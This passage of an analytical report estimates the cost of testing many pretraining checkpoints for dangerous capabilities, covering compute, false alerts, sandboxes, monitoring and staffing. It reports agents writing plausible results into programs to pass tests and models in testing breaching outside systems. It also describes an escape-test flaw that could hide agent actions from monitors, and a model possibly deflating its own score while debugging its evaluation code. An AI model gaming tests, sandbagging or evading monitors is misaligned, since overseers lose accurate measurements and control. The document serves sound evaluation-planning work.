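A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining doesn't follow instructions, so it would fail most of Suites B and C. Suite A is easier to adapt, because a few solved examples in the prompt can show the model what kind of answer to give. Examples don't always improve accuracy, though. With five examples, the largest Pythia model's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 95.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but fell from 70.5% to 67.3% on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

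For the agentic suites, the developer has to give each checkpoint a short course of post-training first. The Shanghai paper describes doing this periodically during pretraining, and Anthropic's early policy also included fine-tuning, or extra training on a small set of data, in its tests. If the developer trains each checkpoint on P tokens, the compute for 1,000 checkpoints is 1,000P/D as a share of pretraining:

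| Training tokens per checkpoint | Total for 1,000 checkpoints | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 billion | 0.7% |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.7% |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 67% |

At 1 billion tokens per checkpoint, the preparation takes three times as much compute as Suite B. But it takes less chip time, 6.7% of pretraining compared with 11% for the suite, because training uses the chips more efficiently.

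There is little public evidence on how many tokens are enough. One fine-tuning attempt by the Agaram developers took 3.7 hours on a single H100 and cost about $11.50, compared with $4,765 for pretraining. Repeating it on all 74 copies would have cost about $850, or 18% of the pretraining bill. The share would be much smaller for a large model trained on far more data, provided the fine-tuning data did not grow in proportion. Full post-training at every checkpoint would be impractical. If each run took 1.6% of the GPU-hours needed to train the model once, as EngGPT2's did, 1,000 runs would take 16 times as many GPU-hours as that training.

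A checkpoint can also look weaker than a finished model with the same amount of training. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on both general tests and mathematics. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, towards the end of a run. This tends to improve the model, but a checkpoint from mid-run has not yet gone through it. The developer could complete the schedule on a copy of the checkpoint before testing it, but that adds training tokens to every round.

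During pretraining, a helpful-only version needs no extra training if the short post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and leaves out refusals. Once the main run reaches post-training and the model learns to refuse, the developer has to train a separate helpful-only version of each checkpoint it wants to test fully. Testing both versions adds another round of evaluations for each checkpoint.

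Before testing, the Agaram developers also had to convert their checkpoints to a different file format. They compared the outputs of one converted checkpoint with those of the original, and they matched closely. This check takes little work, and without it a conversion error could make a capable model look weak at every checkpoint.

### How late the results arrive

If a round takes 24 hours and the developer saves a checkpoint every two hours, twelve rounds run at once, and each result arrives twelve checkpoints later. Pausing training to wait for each result would add 1,000 days to an 83-day run. If the developer has chips for only six rounds at once, the backlog reaches 500 rounds by the end of training, and the last result arrives about 83 days later.

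A one-day delay matters little when the change is gradual. If the score climbs steadily to 50% over the run, it rises only 0.6 points over twelve checkpoints, far too little for Suite B to detect. The delay is more serious when an ability jumps, or when staff start using each new version immediately. If the developer goes back to the checkpoint where the ability appeared, it also loses a day of training, or about 1.2% of the run.

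A Suite C round would probably take longer than 24 hours, because extra chips let more attempts run at once but do little to speed up a single one. In the Huawei tests, a chip handling eight requests generated about 67 tokens a second for each. At that speed, generating the output takes 41 hours if a tenth of an attempt's 100 million tokens are output and 17 days if all of them are, excluding time for reading and tool use. With a checkpoint every two hours, about 20 rounds would be running at once in the first case and about 200 in the second. A Suite B attempt would take only about four hours even if all its tokens were output.

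Short tests can also take a long time if they wait for GPUs. At the Shanghai laboratory, evaluation jobs waited longest in the queue, although they were the shortest jobs and needed the fewest GPUs. The laboratory reserved most of the cluster for pretraining and submitted evaluations in large batches at low priority. Once a job started, it wasted much of its GPU time. In a programming test of a model with 7 billion weights, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time. The GPU then sat idle for another 19% while other processors ran the programs that the model had written.

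The laboratory's engineers changed the system so that each server loaded the model once instead of once per dataset. They also moved the scoring to ordinary processors and balanced the work across GPUs. On a job with 63 datasets, the changes made the whole evaluation 1.3 times faster with one server and 1.8 times faster with four. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which covers a model with a trillion weights, reports that a redesigned evaluation system cut the time per checkpoint by more than two-thirds, from days to hours.

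To get results quickly, a developer has to set GPUs aside for testing. At factor 5, running one round every two hours would use about 155 GPUs for Suite B and 3,100 for Suite C. Training the model over the same 83 days would use about 1,400.

### Checking false alerts

Testing 1,000 checkpoints also produces many false alerts. Suppose each round gives ten measures, such as separate scores for virology and network attacks, and the software raises an alert when a measure differs from its earlier value at the usual 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, 10,000 comparisons will produce about 500 alerts, or six a day. Hillebrandt wants training to stop automatically when a test finds a sudden jump. False alerts would then stop the run every four hours on average without a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, which Hillebrandt also proposes.

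The developer can check an alert by repeating the measure that caused it. If each measure uses a tenth of the suite, 500 repeats cost as much as 50 rounds, adding 5% to the total cost. The measure needs to be repeated on both the newer and older checkpoints, because the older one may have had an unusually low score. This raises the added cost to 10%, which is $500,000 for Suite B and $10 million for Suite C at list price. About 25 false alerts would remain after the first repeat, and one or two after a second.

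The cost is higher if the software can only repeat a whole suite. About 400 of the 1,000 checkpoints would have at least one false alert, so repeating those rounds would add 40% to the bill.

A stricter threshold would avoid most of the repeats but require more tasks. To expect only one false alert in the whole run, the developer would have to lower the significance level from 5% to 0.01%. That raises the 7.85 in Miller's formula for the number of tasks to 22.4, so detecting the same change just as reliably takes about 2.9 times as many tasks. For Suite B, the extra tasks would add more than $9 million over the run, so repeating the measures is much cheaper.

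Dividing a suite into ten measures also makes each measure less precise. Suite B would have only ten tasks per measure, and the smallest change a measure could reliably detect would grow from about 5 points to 16. The developer could add tasks, or use one overall score to raise alerts and look at the separate measures afterwards. A single score would cut false alerts from 500 to 50, but it would also make a jump in one narrow skill easier to miss.

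These counts assume the error bars are right. If the standard errors are half the correct size, which is within the range Messing found, about a third of the comparisons will raise an alert when nothing has changed, producing about 3,300 false alerts. Repeating the tests on both checkpoints for each false alert would add about two-thirds to the testing bill.

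## Infrastructure and staff

When training produces a new checkpoint every two hours for 83 days, nobody can start each round of tests by hand. Software has to detect the checkpoint, load it, run and score the tests, and alert someone when something goes wrong. A fault at almost any step can make a capable model look weak. The sandboxes where the tests run must also be secure enough to hold models that are good at hacking. OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026 to strengthen its sandboxes.

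### From a saved checkpoint to a score

The evaluation system can find new checkpoints by checking storage every few minutes. It must wait for each save to finish, or it will load an incomplete model. If the training software deletes old checkpoints to free up space, the system needs its own copies. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per weight, 1,000 checkpoints take up 671 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs about $13,400 a month.

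The system also has to keep track of which checkpoint it is testing. After a hardware failure, the training run repeats some steps and may save a second checkpoint with the same step number. A hash, a short code computed from the weights, would tell the two apart. Kapoor and colleagues had a similar problem when using models hosted by other companies. Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch could not be compared. OpenRouter could by default run the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. A developer could make either mistake on its own servers.

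Next, the system converts the weights to the format its servers use and loads them onto GPUs. Suppose this takes ten minutes. A round of Suite A needs only about 3 GPU-hours, and 16 idle GPUs use another 2.7 during loading. For Suite B, 155 idle GPUs use 26 GPU-hours, or about 8% of the round. Running Suite A on servers that have already loaded the checkpoint for Suite B avoids loading it twice.

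Each agentic attempt needs its own sandbox, so Suite B uses 1,000 sandboxes a round and a million over the whole run. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. They had to write their own software to manage the machines, which they describe as a significant engineering project.

At an assumed $0.10 an hour for a small virtual machine, Suite B's sandboxes cost $100,000 over the run if each attempt takes an hour. If each attempt takes four hours, they cost $400,000, about half as much as the GPUs. The system has to delete each sandbox after use. If it failed to delete 1% of them, 10,000 unused machines would be running by the end, at a cost of $24,000 a day.

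A server fault during an attempt can look like a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents neither retried nor reported an error when they reached a provider's usage limit, so the evaluation counted the attempt as a failure. An overloaded server at the developer could have the same effect. An update can also break the scaffold. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and the scaffolds' developers had to change their code before they could test the new models.

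Some grading problems make a model look more capable than it is. On one benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which an agent had found the answers online. On two others, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

The grader should record infrastructure errors separately from successes and failures. Counting every error as a failure makes the score too low. Leaving errors out can make it too high, because crashes often happen on demanding tasks. Rerunning the crashed attempts is usually better.

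Storing the transcripts is cheap if the system saves each token only once. At about four bytes per token, Suite B produces 4 gigabytes a round and 4 terabytes over the run. But a simple logging program would save the history again each time the scaffold resends it. With 1,000 steps per attempt, Suite B would then need about 2,000 terabytes, which would cost $40,000 a month to store.

Finally, the system has to detect its own faults. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the evaluations when they discovered that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to throw the results away. In the worked case, a fault that goes undetected for a week spoils 84 rounds, which wastes about $65,000 of GPU time for Suite B and $1.3 million for Suite C.

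Testing an old model once a day can catch such faults. Its weights never change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the infrastructure has probably changed. These daily tests would add about 8% to the number of rounds.

### Infrastructure errors

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much the machines running an evaluation can affect its score. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the official ones. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of cluster errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

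Each attempt ran in a container, a lightweight kind of sandbox. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed it the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. Anthropic then ran the tasks with six different limits, keeping the model and scaffold the same.

| Limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
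|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount removed most of the errors but barely changed the score, because most attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The model could then install large packages or run heavy test programs, and it solved tasks it could not solve before.

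For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic considers a hard limit of three times the recommended computing resources a reasonable compromise. That makes sense for comparing models on a public benchmark, but a higher limit seems better for a dangerous capability evaluation, because an attacker can rent a larger machine.

The developer has to keep the chosen limit the same throughout the run. On Anthropic's evidence, switching from the strictest limit to none would raise the score by about 6 points. Suite B can detect a 5-point change, so the developer might mistake the increase for a new ability.

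A strict limit can also hide progress even if nobody changes it. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models began by installing a standard set of data science packages and ran out of memory before they wrote any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. If a model starts installing large packages halfway through training, its score on such a task could fall while its general ability rises.

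The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 software repair tasks ten times each and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the servers were busier at some hours, but they did not measure the variation. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of gaps under 3 points on public leaderboards unless they know the setups match. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by reserving the same machines for every round.

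Benchmark developers have begun to use the same method. Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran its tasks with plenty of spare resources, then set limits that did not affect the results. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Using a helpful-only model should remove most of the refusals.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable package.

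Agents often recover from errors, so an obstacle in a failed attempt did not necessarily cause the failure. But if half of all attempts fail and 40% of those failures involve an obstacle, obstacles may have caused up to 20% of all attempts to fail. The model would score 50%, while its real success rate could be as high as 70%.

Rerunning crashed attempts is cheap by comparison. At the highest error rate in Anthropic's study, Suite B would lose 58 attempts a round. Rerunning them all would add at most 6% to the bill, or about $45,000 of GPU time over 1,000 rounds.

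### What containment costs

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way of running code, but checked each workload before letting it resume. Nearly every agentic evaluation needs to run code, so a developer in this position would have to stop Suites B and C but could continue Suite A, whose questions need no tools.

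Some work stayed paused for weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads for its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that it would move safety and alignment work first. OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their workloads met the new requirements, however long that took.

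OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a response to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The company had also found signs that Astra's hacking ability might have reached "Critical", the level at which its own policy called for a pause, so the incident was only one reason for the delay.

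OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. In the worked case, pretraining uses about 1,400 GPUs. If they all sat idle for two weeks, the developer would lose 470,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.2 million, which is more than the $775,000 of GPU time for all 1,000 rounds of Suite B. The developer would probably use the GPUs for something else, but a delayed release might cost it far more than the idle time.

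Monitoring costs money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's new system checks the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, though the share varies a lot between workloads. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

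| 1,000 rounds | GPU cost | GPU cost with 20% for monitoring | Share of pretraining chip time with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite B | $775,000 | $930,000 | 13% |
| Suite C | $15.5 million | $18.6 million | 264% |

Alerts also take up staff time. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Hacking evaluations are harder to monitor because the model is supposed to attack something, and the monitor has to distinguish the permitted target from everything else. If one in 10,000 of Suite B's attempts caused a false alarm, the teams would be paged about 100 times over the run, or more than once a day.

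On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours, which is long enough to save another checkpoint in the worked case. Most of the delay came from the failed stop and the confusion that followed.

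OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which describes the policy OpenAI published on 18 November. The length agrees with OpenAI's earlier statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. The servers that run the models enforce the order, so research projects don't need to build their own controls.

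Before restarting frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. In a separate review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several more, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

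OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this kind of attack on the company's systems as continuous. A developer should therefore budget for regular sandbox tests as well as model tests. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. A benchmark that works on live websites would not run in such a system unless somebody first built an offline copy.

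After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic said its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Weaker checkpoints could run under cheaper safeguards. OpenAI requires the new monitoring in training and evaluations with tools only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has stricter rules for Astra. But a developer testing every checkpoint doesn't know in advance which one will reach such a capability threshold. Using the strictest rules from the start costs more, but the first checkpoint with a dangerous hacking ability would then already be in a secure sandbox.

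### The people

Software can run the attempts, but people still have to write and repair the tasks and interpret unusual results. Setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared system that reduced setup to hours. Writing new tasks takes longer, because someone has to design each one, check that it can be solved and look for ways a model could cheat.

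Tasks also need repairs. According to Snorkel AI's figures, version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench changed or dropped 38% of the earlier tasks. If a developer repairs a task during a training run, it has to retest the earlier checkpoints on the new version to keep the results comparable. After 500 checkpoints, retesting costs $25,000 at list price for one task in Suite B and $2.5 million for one in Suite C. Testing the tasks thoroughly on an older model before the run begins is much cheaper.

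Staff cannot read all the transcripts. One attempt in Suite B produces up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, and a round has 1,000 attempts. Staff have to choose short excerpts, probably with the help of a model that processes all the transcripts first. If that model is as large as the one under test, processing a round's transcripts takes about a quarter as much chip time as running the round, because models process text faster than they generate it.

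A rough budget for Suite B shows where staff time goes. The hours are assumed, but the number of repairs is based on Terminal-Bench and the number of alerts comes from the earlier calculation.

| Work | Assumption | Hours over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 100 tasks | 40 hours each | 4,000 |
| Repairing 38 tasks | 8 hours each | 300 |
| Keeping the system running | Three engineers for 12 weeks | 1,440 |
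| Reading transcripts | Ten excerpts a round, 15 minutes each | 2,500 |
| Investigating alerts that remain after one repeat | 25 alerts, 8 hours each | 200 |

Staff time totals about 8,400 hours. At $100 an hour, this costs $840,000, slightly more than the GPUs. A leading AI company may well pay two or three times that rate. The budget leaves out the teams on call for security alerts.

Most of this work doesn't depend on the number of checkpoints. If the developer tested only 100 of the 1,000, the GPU cost would fall by 90% but staff hours would fall by only about 29%. For a developer that already has a good suite and staff to maintain it, testing more checkpoints mainly requires more compute.

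By contrast, the expert study with 32 participants described earlier would take up to 512 hours of participants' time per checkpoint. Repeating it for 1,000 checkpoints would take more than 1,000 people working full time for the whole training run. The developer would also need new participants each time, because anyone who repeated the task would do better on the second try.

Developers already use their models to save staff time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how staff, under time pressure, used the model to help debug its own evaluation infrastructure. This is understandable because the newest model may be the best programmer available, but it gives the model a chance to affect its own score.

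The model might mistakenly "fix" a crash by making the grader count an unfinished attempt as a failure. The software would then run smoothly but report a score that is too low. A model could also do this on purpose to appear less capable, and staff in a hurry might not notice.

A bad change to the evaluation code is more dangerous when the same code tests 1,000 checkpoints, because it affects every later result. A developer can reduce the danger by using an older model for debugging, having a person review each change to the grader, and rerunning the old control model afterwards.

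### Outside testers

Outside testers have less time and less control over the machines. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. In the same report, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released. Developers that test checkpoints during training still need to test the final version.

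Usage limits can matter more than the number of days. Suppose a tester may send a million tokens a minute. If the limit counts only new tokens, a round of Suite B takes about 17 hours. If it also counts the history that the scaffold resends at each step, a round with 1,000 steps per attempt takes nearly a year.

Spending limits can be just as tight. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their evaluations in 2025, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month, even for customers at the highest level, and larger evaluations needed special approval. At the assumed list price, that would cover exactly one round of Suite B a month, and one round of Suite C would take 20 months. Outside evaluators therefore cannot test every checkpoint without a special arrangement with the developer.

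Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers face short deadlines and limited access because the testing is voluntary. Companies choose whether to give testers access, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This may explain why more money alone would not fix the short deadlines and limited access.

Building harder tests is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws to build the benchmark responsibly. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders.

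Twenty tasks of this kind would cost $1 million to $2 million. Spread over 1,000 rounds of Suite C, that is $1,000 to $2,000 a round, compared with about $15,500 for the GPUs. For an outside tester who runs a single round, the tasks would cost 10 to 20 times as much as the tokens at list price. The tasks also lose much of their value once somebody publishes the flaws, because later models may be trained on the published descriptions.

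One leading AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save the purchase price, but it would also send a model with strong hacking skills to examine real systems during a test.

### Can compute replace staff?

The compute available for evaluations will probably grow faster than the number of people who can run them. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and the developer spends a fixed share of it on evaluation while doubling its evaluation staff every year. After three years, each person would be responsible for about 16 times as much evaluation compute. If the extra compute produced more transcripts of the same length, a team that could initially read 1% of them could now read only about 0.06%.

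This favours tests that software can run and score. It also favours testing more checkpoints, since most of the staff work in the budget above happens once per suite. A developer can also use models for much of the reading. OpenAI's monitor, for example, passes only suspicious activity to its more expensive investigators and only the most serious cases to people.

It is hard to know what the automated readers miss. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the transcripts that their software had flagged, which shows how often a flag was right but not how many problems the software overlooked. Staff should therefore read a random sample of unflagged transcripts too. If they read 1,000 and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the share of unflagged transcripts with a problem that a person would notice.

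More compute can't easily replace the people who write good tasks. Models can write tasks quickly, but someone still has to check that each task tests the right ability and that its grader works. More compute may add to this work, because longer attempts give the model being tested more ways to cheat or break the sandbox. When a score approaches a safety threshold, people have to decide whether the score is real and whether to stop training. They may have only hours to do so before the next checkpoint arrives.

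## Ways to make a round cheaper, and what each loses

Most staff work happens once per suite, so the main way to make frequent testing affordable is to use less compute per round. Evaluators can give the checkpoint fewer questions or tasks, or stop its attempts before they finish. Researchers have cut the cost of multiple-choice tests more than a hundredfold, but the cost of agentic tests only by a factor of two or three. Most of these researchers wanted to compare finished models, and their methods don't always suit a developer looking for a new dangerous ability.

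### A small set of questions

A large benchmark contains many questions that are nearly redundant, because a model that solves a hard algebra problem will almost always solve an easy one. Item response theory, which exam designers use for tests such as the SAT, expresses this in numbers. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. Each question also has a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. That chance is:

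p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Suppose a is 1 for every question, and a model solves questions of difficulty −1 and 0 but fails one of difficulty 2. The ability that makes these three results most likely is about 1.2, which gives the model a 56% chance of solving a new question of difficulty 1. In the same way, an evaluator who knows the difficulty of every question can estimate a model's score on thousands of them from its answers to a few.

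The questions' difficulties are estimated from the results of models that have already been tested. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used the results of 395 models on several benchmarks, including MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. It fitted the theory to three-quarters of the models, sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar difficulty and demands, and kept one question from each group. A new model answers only those 100 questions, which give two estimates of its score. The first weights each answer by the size of its group, and the second uses the fitted formula to predict the answers to all the other questions. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two.

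The estimate was off by about 2 percentage points on average for models newer than those used in the fitting. In another test with randomly chosen models, the error was below about 4 points for all but one very weak model.

Random sampling, without the theory, would achieve much of the 140-fold reduction in questions. For a model that scores 50%, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and a sample of 400 by about 2. Going from 14,000 questions to 400 is already a 35-fold reduction, so careful selection contributes a further factor of about four.

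In the worked case, the method would save compute where the developer least needs to save it. Cutting Suite A from 5,000 questions to 100 saves 98% of its tokens, but a round takes only about 3 GPU-hours, and loading the checkpoint takes nearly as many. Over 1,000 rounds, the developer would save about $7,600 of GPU time, enough to pay for 76 hours of staff work at $100 an hour.

### Rough tests first

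Perlitz and colleagues developed Flash-HELM, a procedure that runs HELM's language tests with up to 200 times less compute and changes the ranking only slightly. A new model first answers a small subset of the questions, which gives its approximate rank. Only models that seem to belong near the top answer more.

The procedure works because a rough ranking needs very little data. When Perlitz and colleagues used a tenth of the questions, the order of the models barely changed, and with a four-hundredth, the models still fell into the same small groups. However, models next to each other often swapped places even when every question was used. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably more alike than most of those models, so a rough test is unlikely to rank them correctly.

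Flash-HELM also saves so much because most models are far from the top of the ranking. In a training run, the newest checkpoint is usually close to the best so far, so nearly every checkpoint would get the full test under the same rule. A developer would have to use some other signal to decide when to run the full test, such as a rise in the score since the last full round.

The paper found that removing questions from every dataset did little harm, but removing whole datasets made the ranking much less reliable. This finding does carry over, so a developer who wants a smaller Suite A should keep some questions on every subject instead of dropping a subject such as virology.

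### Choosing questions as the model answers

A model may go from guessing to answering expert questions during pretraining, so no fixed set of 100 questions suits every checkpoint. Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. In item response theory, a question provides a²p(1 − p) units of information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information is greatest when p is 50%. If a is 1, a question of difficulty 2 provides 0.25 units about a model of ability 2 but only 0.10 about a model of ability 0.

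The software starts every model on the same question, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and then picks whichever remaining question gives the most information. The next question is easier after a wrong answer and harder after a correct one. The test ends after a fixed number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this on pretraining checkpoints. They used six open models with up to 65 billion weights, 61 to 94 checkpoints of each, and six benchmarks. The difficulties came from 102 other models. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of the rises and falls between consecutive checkpoints and divided by the overall change. A steady climb gives a value of about 1, and higher values mean a noisier curve.

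| Questions per benchmark | Noise with random questions | Noise with adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptive questions gave a smoother curve than 500 random ones, which should reduce false alerts, a major problem when testing 1,000 checkpoints. The fixed sets from tinyBenchmarks did badly, with a noise value of 30.5 at 100 questions. A set that estimates a finished model's score well can therefore be a poor choice for tracking a model across checkpoints.

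The number of questions needed for a given precision also changed during training. For one model on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, it rose from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway through. Another model's accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off in the last 30% of training, while the adaptive estimate of its ability continued to rise.

The method is weakest when a model becomes better than all the models used to set the difficulties. Questions that none of those models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, even if some are much harder than others. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulties regularly. An adaptive test does still give a very capable model the hardest questions.

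### Leaving out agentic tasks

For agentic tests, Franck Ndzomga proposes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* keeping only the tasks on which earlier agents succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. Tasks that almost every agent solves, or almost none, do little to show which agent is better.

The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. That makes a pass 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if cost is proportional to the number of tasks, and Hugging Face gives a similar range of 2 to 3.5. The filter cut Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 89 tasks to 39. It cut Online Mind2Web from 300 to 95, which typically saved about $190 per pass. It failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only 4 of the 65 tasks were in the middle range.

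Small sets of tasks predicted agents' rankings much better than their scores. Ndzomga used R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, to measure how well results on a small set predicted agents' scores on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when the test left out one agent at a time, but only 0.65 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Even then, the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. A training run normally keeps one scaffold, so a closer comparison may be the test that predicted each new agent's score from all earlier agents, where R² was 0.71.

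Ndzomga found that most of the benefit came from dropping the hardest tasks, which add mainly noise to a ranking. Those tasks may matter most in a dangerous capability evaluation. Suppose 20 of Suite B's 100 tasks are so hard that no earlier model solved them, and a new checkpoint solves a quarter of them but is otherwise unchanged. The full suite's score rises by 5 points, about the smallest change it can detect. The filtered suite omits those 20 tasks, so its score stays the same.

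Ndzomga advises against using the filter to support claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a large jump in ability. The developer would know a full run was due after a broad jump, because the score on medium tasks would rise, but a narrow jump, such as a new ability to find one kind of software flaw, might not affect that score at all.

### Stopping attempts early

EarlyEval, a method from Shi and colleagues, can reduce the cost of the attempts that remain after filtering by stopping each one once its outcome seems clear. In one of their examples, an agent took 45 steps to repair a program. It made its only code change, which was correct, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing. Other agents show early signs of failure, such as repeating the same edit and getting the same error.

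Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 finished attempts with known outcomes. They cut each attempt off after every step and labelled every partial attempt with the final result. They then trained two decision-tree predictors on these partial attempts, one for success and one for failure. The predictors use signs such as repeated commands, error messages and the time since the last edit. They also use the overlap between the agent's work and the reference solution if the benchmark publishes one. When a new agent works on a task, both predictors run after every step, which takes less than a millisecond. Once either predictor's confidence is high enough, the software ends the attempt and records the predicted outcome.

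The table gives the results at the confidence limits that Shi and colleagues recommend. They always tested the predictors on an agent that was not in the training data.

| Benchmark | Confidence limit | Steps saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score | Stopped as failures but would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26% | 29% | 1.1 points | 3% |
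| Toolathlon (tool use) | 90% | 23% | 29% | 0.9 points | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 25% | 28% | 2.1 points | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 85% | 18% | 17% | 2.0 points | 8% |

The last column is a share of the attempts the failure predictor stopped. A lower confidence limit saves more steps but makes the scores less accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, a limit of 75% saved 63% of the steps and raised the average error to 4.1 points.

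The method tends to underrate strong agents. With an unfamiliar model on Terminal-Bench, scores fell by 2 points on average, but the score of Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold, one of the three best agents, fell by 4.6. This is probably because strong agents recover from difficulties that stop weaker ones, while the predictor was trained mostly on agents that did not recover. A checkpoint better than every model in the training data could be underrated even more.

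Rare successes are a bigger problem. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, an ideal predictor would be 99% confident of failure before each attempt began. With a limit of 95%, the software would stop all 100 attempts immediately. Its predictions would be right 99% of the time, but the developer would never see the one success. AISI also found that models solved some hacking tasks only with a higher token limit. Early stopping might have ended some of those attempts, since they may have seemed likely to fail for most of their length.

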